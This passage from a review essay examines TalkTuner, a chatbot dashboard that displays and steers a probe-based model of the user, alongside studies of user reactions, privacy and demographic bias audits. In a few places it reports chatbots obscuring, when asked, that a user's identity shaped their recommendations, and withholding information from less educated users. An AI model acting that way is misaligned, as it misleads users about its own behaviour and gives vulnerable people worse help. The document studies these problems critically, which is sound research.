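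In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend sparse autoencoders, another method that did badly in the benchmark. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many separate features. With better selection and labelling of these features, the method came close to the score of LoRA, a way of retraining a model that takes little compute. LoRA averaged 0.615 in the original comparison, still below prompting, and the new result doesn't strengthen the case for vectors taken from probes.

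The most useful comparison for a dashboard would be between two ways of implementing the same button. When a user pins "male", the dashboard could add a vector to the chatbot's activations, as it does now, or insert a hidden sentence such as "The user is a man" before the chatbot answers. Chen and colleagues did not test the second option, so we can't tell whether the benefit of pinning comes from steering or simply from having a button. Steering does have the clear advantage that its strength can be adjusted smoothly.

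The privacy argument for steering is weaker than it looks, because any gain depends on what the provider keeps. A pinned attribute doesn't appear in the transcript, but the provider's system needs the user's choice of "male" to add the right vector, and it could store that choice as easily as a message. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, argue that steering is better for privacy because the vectors and strengths contain no information that identifies a person. That is true of the vectors, which are the same for everybody, but a strength setting attached to someone's account still reveals that they prefer cheap restaurants, or that they told a chatbot they were poor.

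There is a sound argument that steering resists drift, but little direct evidence. The system applies the vector afresh to every answer, so the correction cannot drop out of the model's context. But a hidden sentence would have the same advantage if the system inserted it before every answer, and it would take up very little space. The answers in *AxBench* were at most 128 tokens long, each to a single instruction, so its results don't show what happens after twenty turns.

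Steering every token of an answer may be unnecessary. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering only a few tokens, sometimes just one, often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer and did less harm to the model's general abilities. Later tokens can draw on an altered token just as they draw on the words of a prompt. If this held for user attributes, TalkTuner could steer only the start of each answer.

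### Letting users set the strength

TalkTuner's users can choose a category but not the steering strength N, which the designers set. Bo and colleagues built a chatbot that lets users set the strength. It steers along preferences, such as budget or luxury, instead of facts about the user. Asked where to have dinner, it suggests casual chain restaurants at −100 and Michelin-starred ones at +100. The underlying method is much the same as TalkTuner's, since the vectors are the weights of linear probes. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, 50 to 80 responses for each end of each scale.

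They first tested the steering without users, on five open models with between 1.6 and 9 billion parameters. The models answered 30 real requests for things like recipes, gifts and travel plans. The team scored each answer by how much closer it was to Yelp reviews of, for example, expensive places than to reviews of cheap ones. The preferences expressed in the answers closely followed the steering strength within a limited range, beyond which the text got worse. The range was about −10 to 10 for two of the models and −30 to 30 for the other three, so a value such as TalkTuner's N = 8 means little outside the model its designers chose it for. The team also tried vectors built from averages, but probe weights worked best on all five models. *AxBench* found the reverse ranking, so the best vector seems to depend on the task.

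In another test, the team steered the five models along a preference and added a sentence to the request that expressed the same preference or the opposite one. For cost, the sentence made a significant difference only in Gemma 2 9B, which they chose for their user study for that reason. They regard some resistance to words as desirable. For example, if a woman on a low income says that she wants to treat herself, the chatbot should suggest something at the top of her own price range rather than a restaurant she could never afford. In a dashboard, the same resistance could be a nuisance, because typing a correction might have little effect for a user who had pinned the wrong category.

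In most of this work, the team steered one preference at a time to keep the model stable. When they combined two, they picked the pair with the least overlap, cuisine and the age of the people an outing was for. The responses still reflected both preferences, with a slight loss at high steering strengths. This is encouraging for dashboards with several controls, though TalkTuner's attributes were not chosen for having little overlap.

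Fourteen people in the United States and Canada then used four versions of the chatbot, in random order. One had no steering (Prompt). Another had a slider for steering strength that users could move at any time (Select). A third asked users to choose between pairs of answers before the conversation started, and used their choices to set the strength (Calibrate). The last adjusted the strength automatically whenever a user's message expressed dissatisfaction, and displayed it as a percentage (Learn). The tasks were to find a gift, a holiday, a restaurant and some recipes. Participants had rated their own preferences beforehand on a scale from 1 to 10, so the team could compare the chatbot's answers with those ratings.

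| Version | Correlation between answers and the user's stated preference | Correlation between answers and the strength applied | Participants who rated it the one they would most likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.11 | no steering | 0 |
| Select | 0.46 | 0.54 | 6 |
| Calibrate | 0.59 | 0.04 | 3 |
| Learn | 0.26 | 0.40 | 5 |

The steered versions together reached a correlation of 0.44 with people's stated preferences, compared with 0.11 for prompting alone. But Calibrate, which matched people's preferences best, produced answers that were almost unrelated to the steering strength applied. One participant ended the calibration at −75, strongly towards budget gifts, then kept asking for designer options in the chat. This match may therefore come as much from what people typed as from the steering. Select provides better evidence for steering because its answers corresponded to both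 the slider setting and the user's preference.

Bo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.46 as significant at the 0.1 percent level, but with 14 independent observations it would not be significant even at the usual 5 percent level. They must have counted several answers from each person as separate observations, which makes the result look firmer than it is. They also call their prompting condition, Prompt, a weak baseline because it gave people no help in expressing what they wanted. A short form asking about budget and taste might have closed much of the gap between prompting and steering.

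The slider was also sometimes hard to use. In 14 percent of cases, participants set it to the opposite side from the preference they had stated earlier. One participant said a number on a scale didn't show whether the chatbot understood the preference the way the user did. Calibration avoided this problem by showing people actual answers, and another participant compared it to choosing between lenses at the eye doctor.

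People's ratings of the four versions were less clear than the correlations. The team found no significant difference in satisfaction, sense of control or likelihood of using the chatbot again. All three steered versions did better than Prompt on only one question, whether the chatbot would remember the user's preferences in future. Each person's favourite was a steered version, and people rated their favourite above Prompt for satisfaction. The satisfaction result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team used each person's own ratings to identify their favourite before comparing it with Prompt.

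In interviews, participants disagreed about how much control they wanted. Those who preferred Select liked to set the price level with the slider and use words for everything else. Others preferred Learn because they could say what was on their minds and leave the adjustment to the system. Learn is closest to TalkTuner's display, since it infers something about the user and shows it as a percentage. Two participants found the percentage helpful, one ignored it because it was too much information, and one felt judged by it. Some participants wanted to change the percentage, but Learn had no control for doing so.

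## What people felt and said when shown the model's picture of them

TalkTuner lets users pin a different category for any attribute on the panel, a control that Learn lacked. They can first open the attribute's drop-down menu to compare categories. For example, a user whose age reads "adult, 70 percent" can check how close the percentage for "adolescent" is.

The readings update after every turn, and an alert appears when one changes. According to Weaver, even "Hi, how are you?" can move the age reading from "child" to "adolescent" or "adult", and mentioning a transistor radio may move it to "older adult". The panel doesn't give reasons for its readings, but a user who sees the age change right after mentioning a radio can guess why.

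### How the study worked

Chen and colleagues tested the system with 19 people, mostly students and researchers. Each did three practical tasks, one with plain chat, one with the panel but no controls, and one with the full dashboard. Participants filled in questionnaires after the first and third interfaces, then gave an interview. Three authors sorted the interview remarks into themes and counted how many people raised each one. No questionnaire followed the panel without controls, so the ratings can't separate the effect of seeing the readings from the effect of being able to change them.

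Everyone used the interfaces in that order, and on average participants were more willing to use the dashboard than plain chat. Part of that preference could come from practice, since by the third task they had spent two tasks learning how to get useful answers out of Llama 2 Chat. Part could come from novelty, because none of them had used such a panel before that day. They also rated plain chat before they knew what the alternative was, and when they rated the dashboard they could easily guess which interface the researchers had built. Tiredness would have made them less willing to use the dashboard. We can't tell from this design how large any of these effects was.

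Other small studies of chat interfaces have varied the order. In *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), for example, 17 people compared plain chat with a version that let them edit the conversation so far. Ten started with plain chat and seven with the editable version. Varying the order would be a problem with TalkTuner because people who have seen the panel can't forget that the chatbot forms a picture of them, so plain chat would no longer be a fair baseline for anyone who used it second. It would be better to give the interfaces to separate groups, but that takes many more than 19 people.

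### How often the panel was right

The panel's readings became more accurate as the conversations went on, reaching 78 percent accuracy after six turns. That figure covers only age, gender and education, not socioeconomic status, the attribute people may be most sensitive about.

At 78 percent accuracy, many users see a mistake. If errors on the three attributes were independent, about 53 percent of users would see at least one (1 − 0.78³ ≈ 0.53).

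The figure is also hard to interpret for this group. Students and researchers are nearly all adults, and most have been to college. If all 19 had been college-educated adults, a panel that always displayed "adult" and "college" and guessed gender at random would have averaged 83 percent. Accuracy rose over the conversation, which suggests that TalkTuner was doing more than this, since a fixed guess doesn't improve. But the study can't show how well the panel would do with a group that included children, pensioners and people who left school early.

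### What people said in the interviews

The counts below come from the interviews and the highlights that Chen and colleagues drew from them. They add up to far more than 19 because many people appear in several rows.

| What participants expressed | People, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| The dashboard was enjoyable and they would like to use it in future | 11 |
| It was engaging or interesting to see | 9 |
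| Surprise that a user model existed or was accurate | 8 |
| A greater sense of transparency | 7 |
| Concern about privacy | 7 |
| Discomfort at the chatbot inferring things about them | 5 |

These counts include only people who brought a subject up, so someone who felt uneasy but talked about something else would not appear in the last row. The sample is also small. Even if the participants had been typical of chatbot users, five people out of 19 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 12 and 49 percent.

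On the questionnaire, participants rated their wish to see the user model 6.11 out of 7 on average, and their wish to use the controls 6.00. The order in which they used the interfaces affects these ratings less than it affects the comparison with plain chat, but novelty could still have raised them a lot.

A later experiment shows that such enthusiasm may be a poor measure of usefulness. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) asked 80 people recruited online to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. One group saw a chart of the personality traits that the model's activations predicted, and the other group did not. Those who saw the chart rated their wish to see it again at 6.05 out of 7, almost the same as in the TalkTuner study. Yet they wrote about as many versions of their instructions as the other group (1.64 against 1.58), ended up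 with chatbots of similar personality, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

Karny and colleagues plausibly suggest that the task may have been too easy, and the ten minutes of chat too short, for the chart to help. Still, people can like a display a lot without acting differently because of it. TalkTuner's ratings are also opinions, and don't show whether anyone got better advice.

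### Whether anyone has repeated the study

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the 19-person study or a larger trial of a live display of the user model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, published that month, still uses TalkTuner as its example of an interface for probing and steering, and mentions only the user findings from 2024. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center held a workshop on the subject in 2025, and the proposals Weaver lists from it include using real conversations in future studies instead of purely artificial data.

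The largest trial of any display of activations, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), randomly assigned 246 participants to a live display, a static one or none. The display covered the chatbot's own traits, such as sycophancy and toxicity, and the main outcome was how well people could anticipate and judge its behaviour. That is relevant to trust, but the trial can't show how people feel when the display is about them.

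Better evidence on that comes from studies that show people conclusions an AI system has drawn from their data. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 regular ChatGPT users. The researchers built a tool that picks out facts from a person's exported chat history and uses a language model to draw further conclusions from them, each with a confidence figure. For example, a request for help with a sick-leave note might lead to "may feel work pressure while sick". Each participant rated about twelve conclusions, half of which they had picked themselves and half of which the tool had picked as the most sensitive, for a total of 215 ratings.

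The tool reads text, not ChatGPT's activations, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT itself makes the same inferences. The tool also uses a long history of chats, whereas TalkTuner uses only the current conversation. People who agree to upload their chat history to a research tool are probably less anxious about privacy than most. But reading a machine's guesses about oneself is a similar experience with either tool, and the study's ratings are much more detailed than a count of remarks.

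### Three kinds of surprise

The eight people who expressed surprise in the TalkTuner study were surprised either that the chatbot had a model of them or that the model was accurate, and the count includes both reactions. Surprise that chatbots model their users at all happens only once, and a sentence of explanation could cause it as easily as a dashboard. Some of the interest people showed in the dashboard probably came from this kind of surprise and would fade with use.

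People's surprise at an accurate guess depends on what the guess is, and each new reading can surprise them again. One of the ChatGPT users said "Oh, my God, it knows" when the tool inferred that she might be socially isolated. She didn't dispute the inference or regret anything she had typed, but she hadn't expected the system to infer this from her earlier conversations. Fifteen of the 18 participants raised a similar concern about how the system could have known.

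Monteiro and colleagues could separate surprise from intrusiveness because participants rated both. The average comfort rating was 4.82 out of 5 for conclusions that people found neither intrusive nor surprising, 3.17 for those they found intrusive but unsurprising, and 1.74 for those they found intrusive and surprising. The last two groups contained only 12 and 23 conclusions, but in a statistical model of all the ratings, surprise also lowered comfort independently of intrusiveness. So people might mind the same guesses less if a panel made them less mysterious. The ChatGPT tool let participants trace every conclusion to the messages behind it, and they used this evidence to decide what was wrong and what to correct. TalkTuner's panel gives a percentage, which doesn't show users what led to the guess.

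The third kind of surprise is discovering that the chatbot's guess about the user changes its answers. A user who isn't surprised that a chatbot has worked out their gender can still be taken aback when they set the dashboard to the other gender and the advice changes. Martin Wattenberg, quoted by Weaver, says of TalkTuner that the same system gives "diametrically opposed answers" depending only on who the user is. Users need the controls to see this, because the display alone shows the guess next to a single answer. Participants who used the controls found differences that they regarded as biased.

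This third discovery may matter most to people. One of the ChatGPT users said that visible recommendations, like advertisements, bothered them less than a system that silently changed how it talked to them, which was "when it gets creepy". That is one person's comment, but a chatbot does this when its internal user model shapes its answers. Future studies should record the three reactions separately, because someone surprised that the model exists needs an explanation, while someone surprised by its effect on the answers may need the controls.

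### Discomfort and privacy

Five of TalkTuner's users were uncomfortable with the chatbot making inferences about them at all. Weaver quotes one who described "an uncomfortable element to thinking that AI is analyzing who I am". Seven raised privacy concerns, some of them about advertising. Fernanda Viégas had a similar reaction to her own system, asking what happens to privacy if a chatbot guesses people's demographics during an ordinary conversation.

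Reactions in the ChatGPT study were positive on average, with a comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5. Participants rated themselves 4.33 for "interested" and 1.67 for "upset". But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one of the twelve conclusions about them. Someone who is happy with eleven conclusions and distressed by the twelfth has a high average rating but may never want to open the panel again.

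Participants were uncomfortable with wrong guesses more often than with correct ones. Of the 215 conclusions, they rated 166 as accurate and were uncomfortable with 15 of those (9 percent). They rated about 34 as inaccurate and were uncomfortable with 22 (roughly 65 percent). *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) found the same pattern in people's reactions to what an AI system inferred from their phones. People who saw accurate inferences were comfortable 66 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people who saw extremely inaccurate ones.

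Mistakes of this sort often came from treating the content of a task as information about the user. In the ChatGPT study, the tool attributed to one person a detail from a job description they had pasted in. It also inferred an interest in acting from a brainstorming session for a business course. TalkTuner could make the same kind of mistake. If a teacher asked for a worksheet in language suited to ten-year-olds, the age reading might move towards "child". That reading would be wrong about the teacher, but it might still be faithful to the chatbot's internal model if the chatbot had begun to write its answers for a child.

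The accurate conclusions that made people uncomfortable were mostly about emotional matters, confidential work, or details of identity that could expose someone to discrimination. One participant objected to a correct conclusion about legal records and gender identity because of the political climate. TalkTuner's categories are generally less sensitive, but gender and poverty can be just as sensitive for some users.

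People also cared about who would use the conclusions. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 when the chatbot's provider used them to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used them, and 2.34 when outside tools used them to act on the person's behalf. Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy gave the provider an average of 3.56. This suggests that the TalkTuner users who mentioned advertising may have been objecting mainly to who might receive the guesses. A panel beside the chat doesn't limit who receives them, and it can even increase the worry by showing users that the chatbot has information about them that could be sold.

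### Having to mark oneself as poor

One participant in the TalkTuner study said that having to select and pin the lowest socioeconomic category on the dashboard "might be a little bit discomforting" for a person of low socioeconomic status. Someone with little money might face this when planning a weekend away, if the panel showed "middle" and the chatbot suggested a hotel they couldn't afford. The worry is reasonable, but the participant was imagining someone else's feelings, and the group was mostly students and researchers, so the comment doesn't establish how people on low incomes feel.

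The problem is still real, because the control makes users describe themselves when the task requires only a price. Typing "I have $200 for the whole weekend" is more precise and less humiliating, and it applies only to this trip, while the pinned category applies to every answer until the user removes it. The cost slider that Bo and colleagues tested has a similar advantage. A rich person who wants a cheap weekend can move it towards "budget" as easily as a poor person can, so nobody has to place themselves in a class.

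But a price control doesn't correct the chatbot's picture of the user. If the chatbot has also assumed that the user owns a car or can take unpaid leave, cheaper hotels won't fix the rest of the plan. The user could correct each assumption by typing, but only after noticing it. That is a reason to let people correct the chatbot's reading of their status, provided that doing so isn't the only way to get affordable suggestions.

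An overestimate can be unwelcome too. In the smartphone study, a participant whose income the system had overestimated said "I am so broke" and worried about what the tax authorities or a burglar might do with the mistake. Other participants thought inaccuracies might be favourable. A TalkTuner user with little money might therefore prefer to leave a wrong reading alone, particularly if they weren't sure who else could see the correction.

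### Showing an unwelcome guess or leaving it hidden

One TalkTuner user, quoted by Weaver, said that if the user model was always there, they would "rather see it and be able to adjust it" than have it be invisible. Hiding a guess about the user spares them the discomfort of reading it, but the chatbot may still use it in its answers.

The argument depends on its first clause being true. TalkTuner adds a sentence to get its readings, and that sentence might prompt a guess the chatbot would not otherwise have made. The panel could then upset someone with a guess that had no effect on the advice they received, and hiding it would do them no harm. So the more hurtful a reading is likely to be, the stronger the evidence a designer should have that it is faithful before showing it.

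Even a correct and relevant guess can upset the person it describes. In the ChatGPT study, one woman read a conclusion that she had persevered through a period of caregiving and intensive coursework. It brought back memories of that time, and she was shocked by how much she had shared with OpenAI. She later reported both interest and distress, and attributed the distress to that one conclusion. Another participant compared the tool to a journal and valued it for showing patterns they hadn't noticed in their own chats.

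Wrong guesses cause the most discomfort, but they are also the ones people most need to see, because pinning the right category may improve the advice. Pinning is little help when a guess is accurate but unwelcome. If a woman doesn't want the chatbot to consider her gender at all, pinning "female" strengthens the guess, and pinning "male" gets her advice meant for a man. Participants in the ChatGPT study wanted to correct or remove wrong conclusions, which is the case TalkTuner was designed for, but with accurate ones they often wanted to limit who could use them and for what.

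The best compromise is probably to tell every user that the chatbot forms a picture of them, but to keep sensitive readings hidden until the user opens them. Several of TalkTuner's users evidently did not suspect that a user model existed, and a panel that nobody mentions is no use to such people. However, a user who never opens the status reading will not find out if it is wrong. An alert could help by showing that a reading had changed without displaying the new category, so that the user could decide whether to look.

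## Biased answers that users found with the dashboard

Nearly half of the 19 people who tried TalkTuner found answers they considered biased. "Bias" can mean that the panel misreads women more often than men, or that the chatbot gives women and men different answers to the same question. People can check for different answers by comparing them, but the comparison can't show whether a difference is unfair, since a man and a woman who ask what to wear to a party may well want different advice.

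### Errors about women and men

Chen and colleagues reported that the panel matched men's descriptions of themselves 70.4 percent of the time and women's 58.6 percent. Both figures average age, gender and education over the whole conversation, including the first few turns, so they are lower than the 78 percent that the panel reached after six turns. Accuracy rose steadily over the conversation for men but hardly improved for women.

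Six of the women had conversations of more than four turns, and the panel showed three of them as men. It also showed two of the three as having "some schooling", the lowest category of education, although everyone in the study had a degree. One of those two had asked for camping ideas, and the other, who wanted an outfit for a party, had written "I don't own any dresses". The panel showed the third woman as a man after she mentioned that she enjoyed outdoor activities.

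These errors follow familiar stereotypes, and the probes' training could explain them. The role-playing models made each invented user's gender apparent, so the training data probably included few women who went camping or owned no dresses. Stereotypes can affect a reading even when they conflict with what users have said about themselves. In an experiment in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), some users said they were adults, but their conversations contained stereotypes about children. The stereotypes raised a probe's score for "child" by about 21 points, although the model never gave that answer when the researchers asked it directly.

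The gap could also come from a default towards "male". A system that leans that way when it is unsure will be right about more men than women, even if it is no better at recognizing men. Holmov and colleagues found that the average user they decoded from three models was male. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), Kimi K2.6, a much larger and newer model than Llama 2, guessed "male" too often when asked about users in real conversations.

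The gap is based on only eight men and eleven women, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may not be statistically significant. If individual users' accuracy typically varied by 25 points around the average, a gap this large would turn up by chance nearly a third of the time.

If the dashboard correctly showed the chatbot's internal model of the three women, the chatbot was advising them as if they were men. A probe that better identified users' actual gender would then only hide the problem. The team reported the dashboard's readings but not the advice the women received.

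### What changed when people switched attributes

Participants found many of the biased answers by pinning a different category and comparing the new answer with the old one. The man the chatbot had offered dresses also asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary. When he moved his socioeconomic status towards "low", the new itinerary lasted eight days. Chen and colleagues had not expected this kind of bias. Another participant changed the education level or the socioeconomic status, apparently to a lower category, and noticed that the answer became much shorter.

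Three people got longer and more detailed answers after pinning their gender as "male", and a fourth, a woman, thought her answers were better with that setting. One of the three asked the chatbot why it hadn't recommended hiking when she said she was a girl. Two of the three were among the women whom the dashboard had misclassified as men. A woman misclassified this way has a reason not to correct the mistake, because selecting "female" might get her less detailed advice.

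A chatbot might reasonably suggest a shorter, cheaper holiday to somebody with little money, but this user had asked for ten days. A result from the team's own tests is harder to defend. Steering towards low status made the chatbot deny that there were any direct flights to Hawaii, which it had just been recommending.

Shorter answers for people with less education are harder to judge. In the same tests, steering towards limited education made the chatbot describe DNA as a special book of instructions for making a living thing. Some readers would find that helpful and others patronizing. But *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models performed worse for users described as having less education or weaker English, and that Anthropic's Claude withheld information from less educated users more often. An answer's length doesn't show whether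 the chatbot has simplified it or left out something the user needed.

### Stereotypes that people want

The man who was offered dresses didn't object to all stereotypes, since he would have welcomed a stereotypical answer for men. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good design for such users may let them understand and control the chatbot's behaviour instead of automatically removing all bias. Their argument is strong for questions of taste, because the same suggestion can please one man and annoy another, and a designer who removes it makes the choice for both.

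*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the difficulty of separating bias from welcome personalization. It found that popular chatbots gave racially stereotypical recommendations whether users had revealed their identity deliberately or through incidental clues, and that the chatbots' replies obscured this when users asked about it. The paper argues that chatbots should indicate when a user's identity has influenced a recommendation. A dashboard is one way to do that, provided its readings faithfully reflect the chatbot's internal model of the user.

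The objection to user control is that what individuals want may be bad for everyone else. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and leave it for later work. Suppose a chatbot suggests nursing to young women and engineering to young men, and most of them like the suggestions. Those users have no reason to use the controls, even though the chatbot is helping to keep the professions segregated by gender.

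Bias is clearer in answers to factual questions. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that models gave older users more conservative answers to factual questions about politically charged subjects such as climate change. A dashboard control for political views would not fix this, because it would let users choose whichever version of the facts they preferred.

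User control also leaves the work to the person getting the worse answers. A woman who gets fuller advice by pinning "male" has to suspect a problem first and then misdescribe herself. I think user control is right for outfits and holidays, but that the provider should be responsible for removing differences in facts, medical care and pay. The right answer can still depend on the user. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, point out that extreme tiredness with nausea may not be an emergency for most men but is a heart attack symptom for many women.

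A dashboard could also let users tell the chatbot to ignore an attribute. TalkTuner has an arrow that sets a category to 0 percent, but steering away from "male" isn't the same as ignoring gender. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested a method closer to this in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They measured how clues about a user shifted a model's activations, then removed the part of the activations along that direction while the model wrote its answer. This often suppressed the influence of the clues better than a written instruction to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyping. But removing one attribute's influence while leaving another's intact worked only for some models and attributes, so an "ignore my gender" button might not work as labelled.

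### What one changed answer can show

After the man planning his Maldives trip changed one setting, the chatbot changed one itinerary. Showing that the chatbot suggests shorter holidays to people with little money would take much more evidence.

Chance could account for some of what participants saw. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a second answer can differ from the first even when nothing else changes. Chen and colleagues avoided this in their 30-question tests of steering by always taking the most likely word. Even then, a small change to the activations can make a model produce a different itinerary for reasons unrelated to wealth. If the chatbot got the length of a trip wrong in one answer out of ten for every kind of user, a person who tried six settings would have a 47 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong itinerary. They would probably remember the error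 if it appeared under "low" socioeconomic status.

The reports of fuller answers for "male" have a similar weakness. If gender had no effect on length, three people who each noticed a difference would all report it in the same direction a quarter of the time. People who saw no difference also had less reason to mention it.

Even a repeatable difference could exaggerate what happens to real users, because steering may push the activations further than anything a person would naturally write. Experiments with text give some support to this concern. Weeber and colleagues conveyed users' identities to seven models in six ways and tested 24 combinations of task and attribute for significant differences between groups. They found differences in 20 combinations when the user stated the attribute outright, in nine when they used real conversation histories, and in only one when they put names in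 the system prompt (the hidden instructions that configure a chatbot).

One explanation they offer is that a model treats an outright statement as a request for personalization. They warn that very explicit clues may lead to overestimates of how much models adapt to their users. Nobody seems to have tested whether this applies to pinning, but a setting of "100 percent male" is a very explicit clue.

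Real users also have several attributes at once, while a person testing the dashboard often changes one at a time. When Yan and colleagues combined clues about two attributes in one conversation, film recommendations changed 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of the changes each produced separately. Adding the separate effects of pinning "female" and "low" status could therefore overstate how differently the chatbot treats a woman with little money.

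The participants' findings still have some value despite these problems. In the 30-question tests, steering an attribute reliably changed the chatbot's advice, so real clues about wealth plausibly affect itineraries too. The same paper by Yan and colleagues provides more direct support. It compared conversations containing clues about race, gender or age with matched conversations without them, on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each conversation ended with a request for five films.

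The further a clue shifted the activations, the more the recommendations tended to change. In one model, the correlation reached 0.87 for clues that the user was Asian. Clues that the user was black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, while clues that the user was white changed them in none. GPT-4o wrote these conversations and put a clue in every user message, so they are still artificial. But the measurements suggest that testing for bias with a dashboard would be fairer if it steered only as far as ordinary clues move the activations.

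### Audits that vary the clues in text

One kind of audit puts the same question to a model many times while varying the clues about who is asking. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from the more common kind, in which a model judges someone else, such as a job applicant. A model could treat every applicant's CV fairly and still give its female users more hesitant career advice. They recommend keeping the wording of the request identical, using clues that occur in real conversations, and choosing the measurements in advance so that researchers can't pick out the differences that happen to be significant.

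Kearney and colleagues placed each of the 8,011 real conversations in PRISM before questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politics and salaries. A doctor checked that the right advice for the symptoms didn't depend on who was asking. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B both answered many of the questions differently for different groups. Llama 3's responses to black and white users, for instance, differed on a little under half of the medical questions.

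For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of each answer, so a question could count as showing a difference between groups even if the model would nearly always have given both the same reply. The largest difference in recommended salary was just over $400. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men, the opposite of what most people would expect.

Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated much of this experiment in 2026 with three other models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, and recorded the answers themselves. Where groups differed significantly, the salary gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On the other subjects, the models answered at most two of 50 questions differently. Individual conversations had a much larger effect and could change a recommended salary by up to $20,000. The best predictor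 was usually the topic of conversation. Luxury travel was associated with higher recommended salaries, and job hunting or a tight budget with lower ones.

The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two users.

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

However, the topics people discuss differ between groups. Younger people talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. A chatbot can therefore disadvantage a group without inferring who belongs to it. Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained probes on these real conversations and found that the probes predicted users' attributes poorly, whereas TalkTuner's probes scored highly on invented users.

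The choice of clue can reverse an audit's conclusion. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The prompts asked for medical, legal or salary advice and conveyed race and gender through names, conversation histories or explicit labels. Some also conveyed race through dialect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two kinds of clue indicated racial bias in opposite directions, and the same was true for gender. An audit using only one kind of clue would have differed from the majority result on the direction of racial bias in 32.4 percent of cases, and of gender bias in 22.6 percent.

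*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Vohra and Ravikiran tested a model's hiring, lending and medical decisions on applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking the model to rank the applicants instead of rating them mattered about as much as the names did.

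Together, the audits suggest that large, consistent differences between groups are less common than a session with TalkTuner would imply, at least for questions with short answers. But such questions leave out much of what people noticed in the dashboard study. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) examined full answers to requests for career advice. GPT-4 and a Llama model refused nobody in any of eight identity groups, but the tone of their answers varied with the user's identity.

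### What the dashboard finds and audits miss

Researchers have to decide what to measure before they start an audit, and they probably wouldn't think to count the days in an itinerary. An audit that accepts only "yes", "no" or a dollar amount also cannot detect a missing hiking trip. With a dashboard, people can look for differences in answers to their own questions, where they know what a good answer would include. They can also easily vary wealth, which none of the four large audits did directly.

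Another advantage of steering is that a user can pin social class to "low" without changing any words in the conversation. When auditors rewrite a question in another dialect, they also change its vocabulary and reading level, and Tonneau and colleagues found that reading level predicted the answers in every combination of model and subject. The advantage is only partial, because if the invented poor users in the probes' training data mostly talked about saving money, the steering vector may carry some of that topic along with social class.

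Audits can estimate how often a difference occurs, how large it is and whether it could be due to chance, which a single user cannot do with a few clicks. They can also cover groups that the panel leaves out. In the audit by Weeber and colleagues, some of the strongest differences involved non-binary users, for whom TalkTuner has no category.

Some biases would also not appear on any panel of user attributes. When Tonneau and colleagues wrote questions in African American English and asked OLMo 2 to infer the user's race, it never identified the user as black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. If its activations contained no guess about race either, a faithful panel would have shown no race, and pinning a different one would not have revealed the cause.

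The evidence from the other models is more favourable to the dashboard. Where the race a model inferred had a significant effect on its advice, that effect was larger than the effect of the race the researchers had tried to convey. For GPT-5.2's salary recommendations, the effect was $1,239 for inferred race and $238 for the race the researchers had tried to convey. A dashboard tries to display the model's guess about the user, although the researchers in this audit got the guess by asking the model, not by reading its activations.

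Researchers can also audit a bias that someone finds with the dashboard. To follow up the Maldives itinerary, they could request ten-day trips to many destinations, reveal the user's wealth through ordinary remarks, generate dozens of answers for each version of the request, and count the days in each itinerary.

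## Whether the dashboard makes trust better founded

One woman thought the chatbot gave her better answers when she pinned her gender as "male", and she trusted it less afterward. She told Chen and colleagues that it felt as if there was "an extra filter over it" that could be keeping information from her. If the answers really did improve, she was right to trust the chatbot less, and without the dashboard she would have trusted it more than it deserved.

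Because of cases like hers, a rise in trust isn't evidence that a dashboard works. Several participants also reported feeling better informed, but that isn't evidence either, since a display can make people feel informed even when it is wrong. A good dashboard would help people rely on the chatbot's answers only when they are sound. Researchers often study calibration, which is easier to measure. It is how closely a person's beliefs about the chatbot match a measure of its behaviour.

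### What TalkTuner's users said about trust

The interviewers asked participants how, if at all, seeing the dashboard had affected their trust in the chatbot. Ten people linked their trust to the accuracy of the user model. One said a correct reading made them trust the chatbot more because it had "a correct opinion on me". The controls also raised trust, since people could fix a wrong reading and get answers that suited them better. Discovering stereotypes often lowered trust. Some participants reported no change, either because the attributes shown didn't matter for their task or because they weren't sure the chatbot had a user model.

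Six participants said the user model partly resembled the way people deal with each other, and one of them found this "very reassuring". The resemblance is a weak reason for trust, because people's first impressions of strangers are often wrong too.

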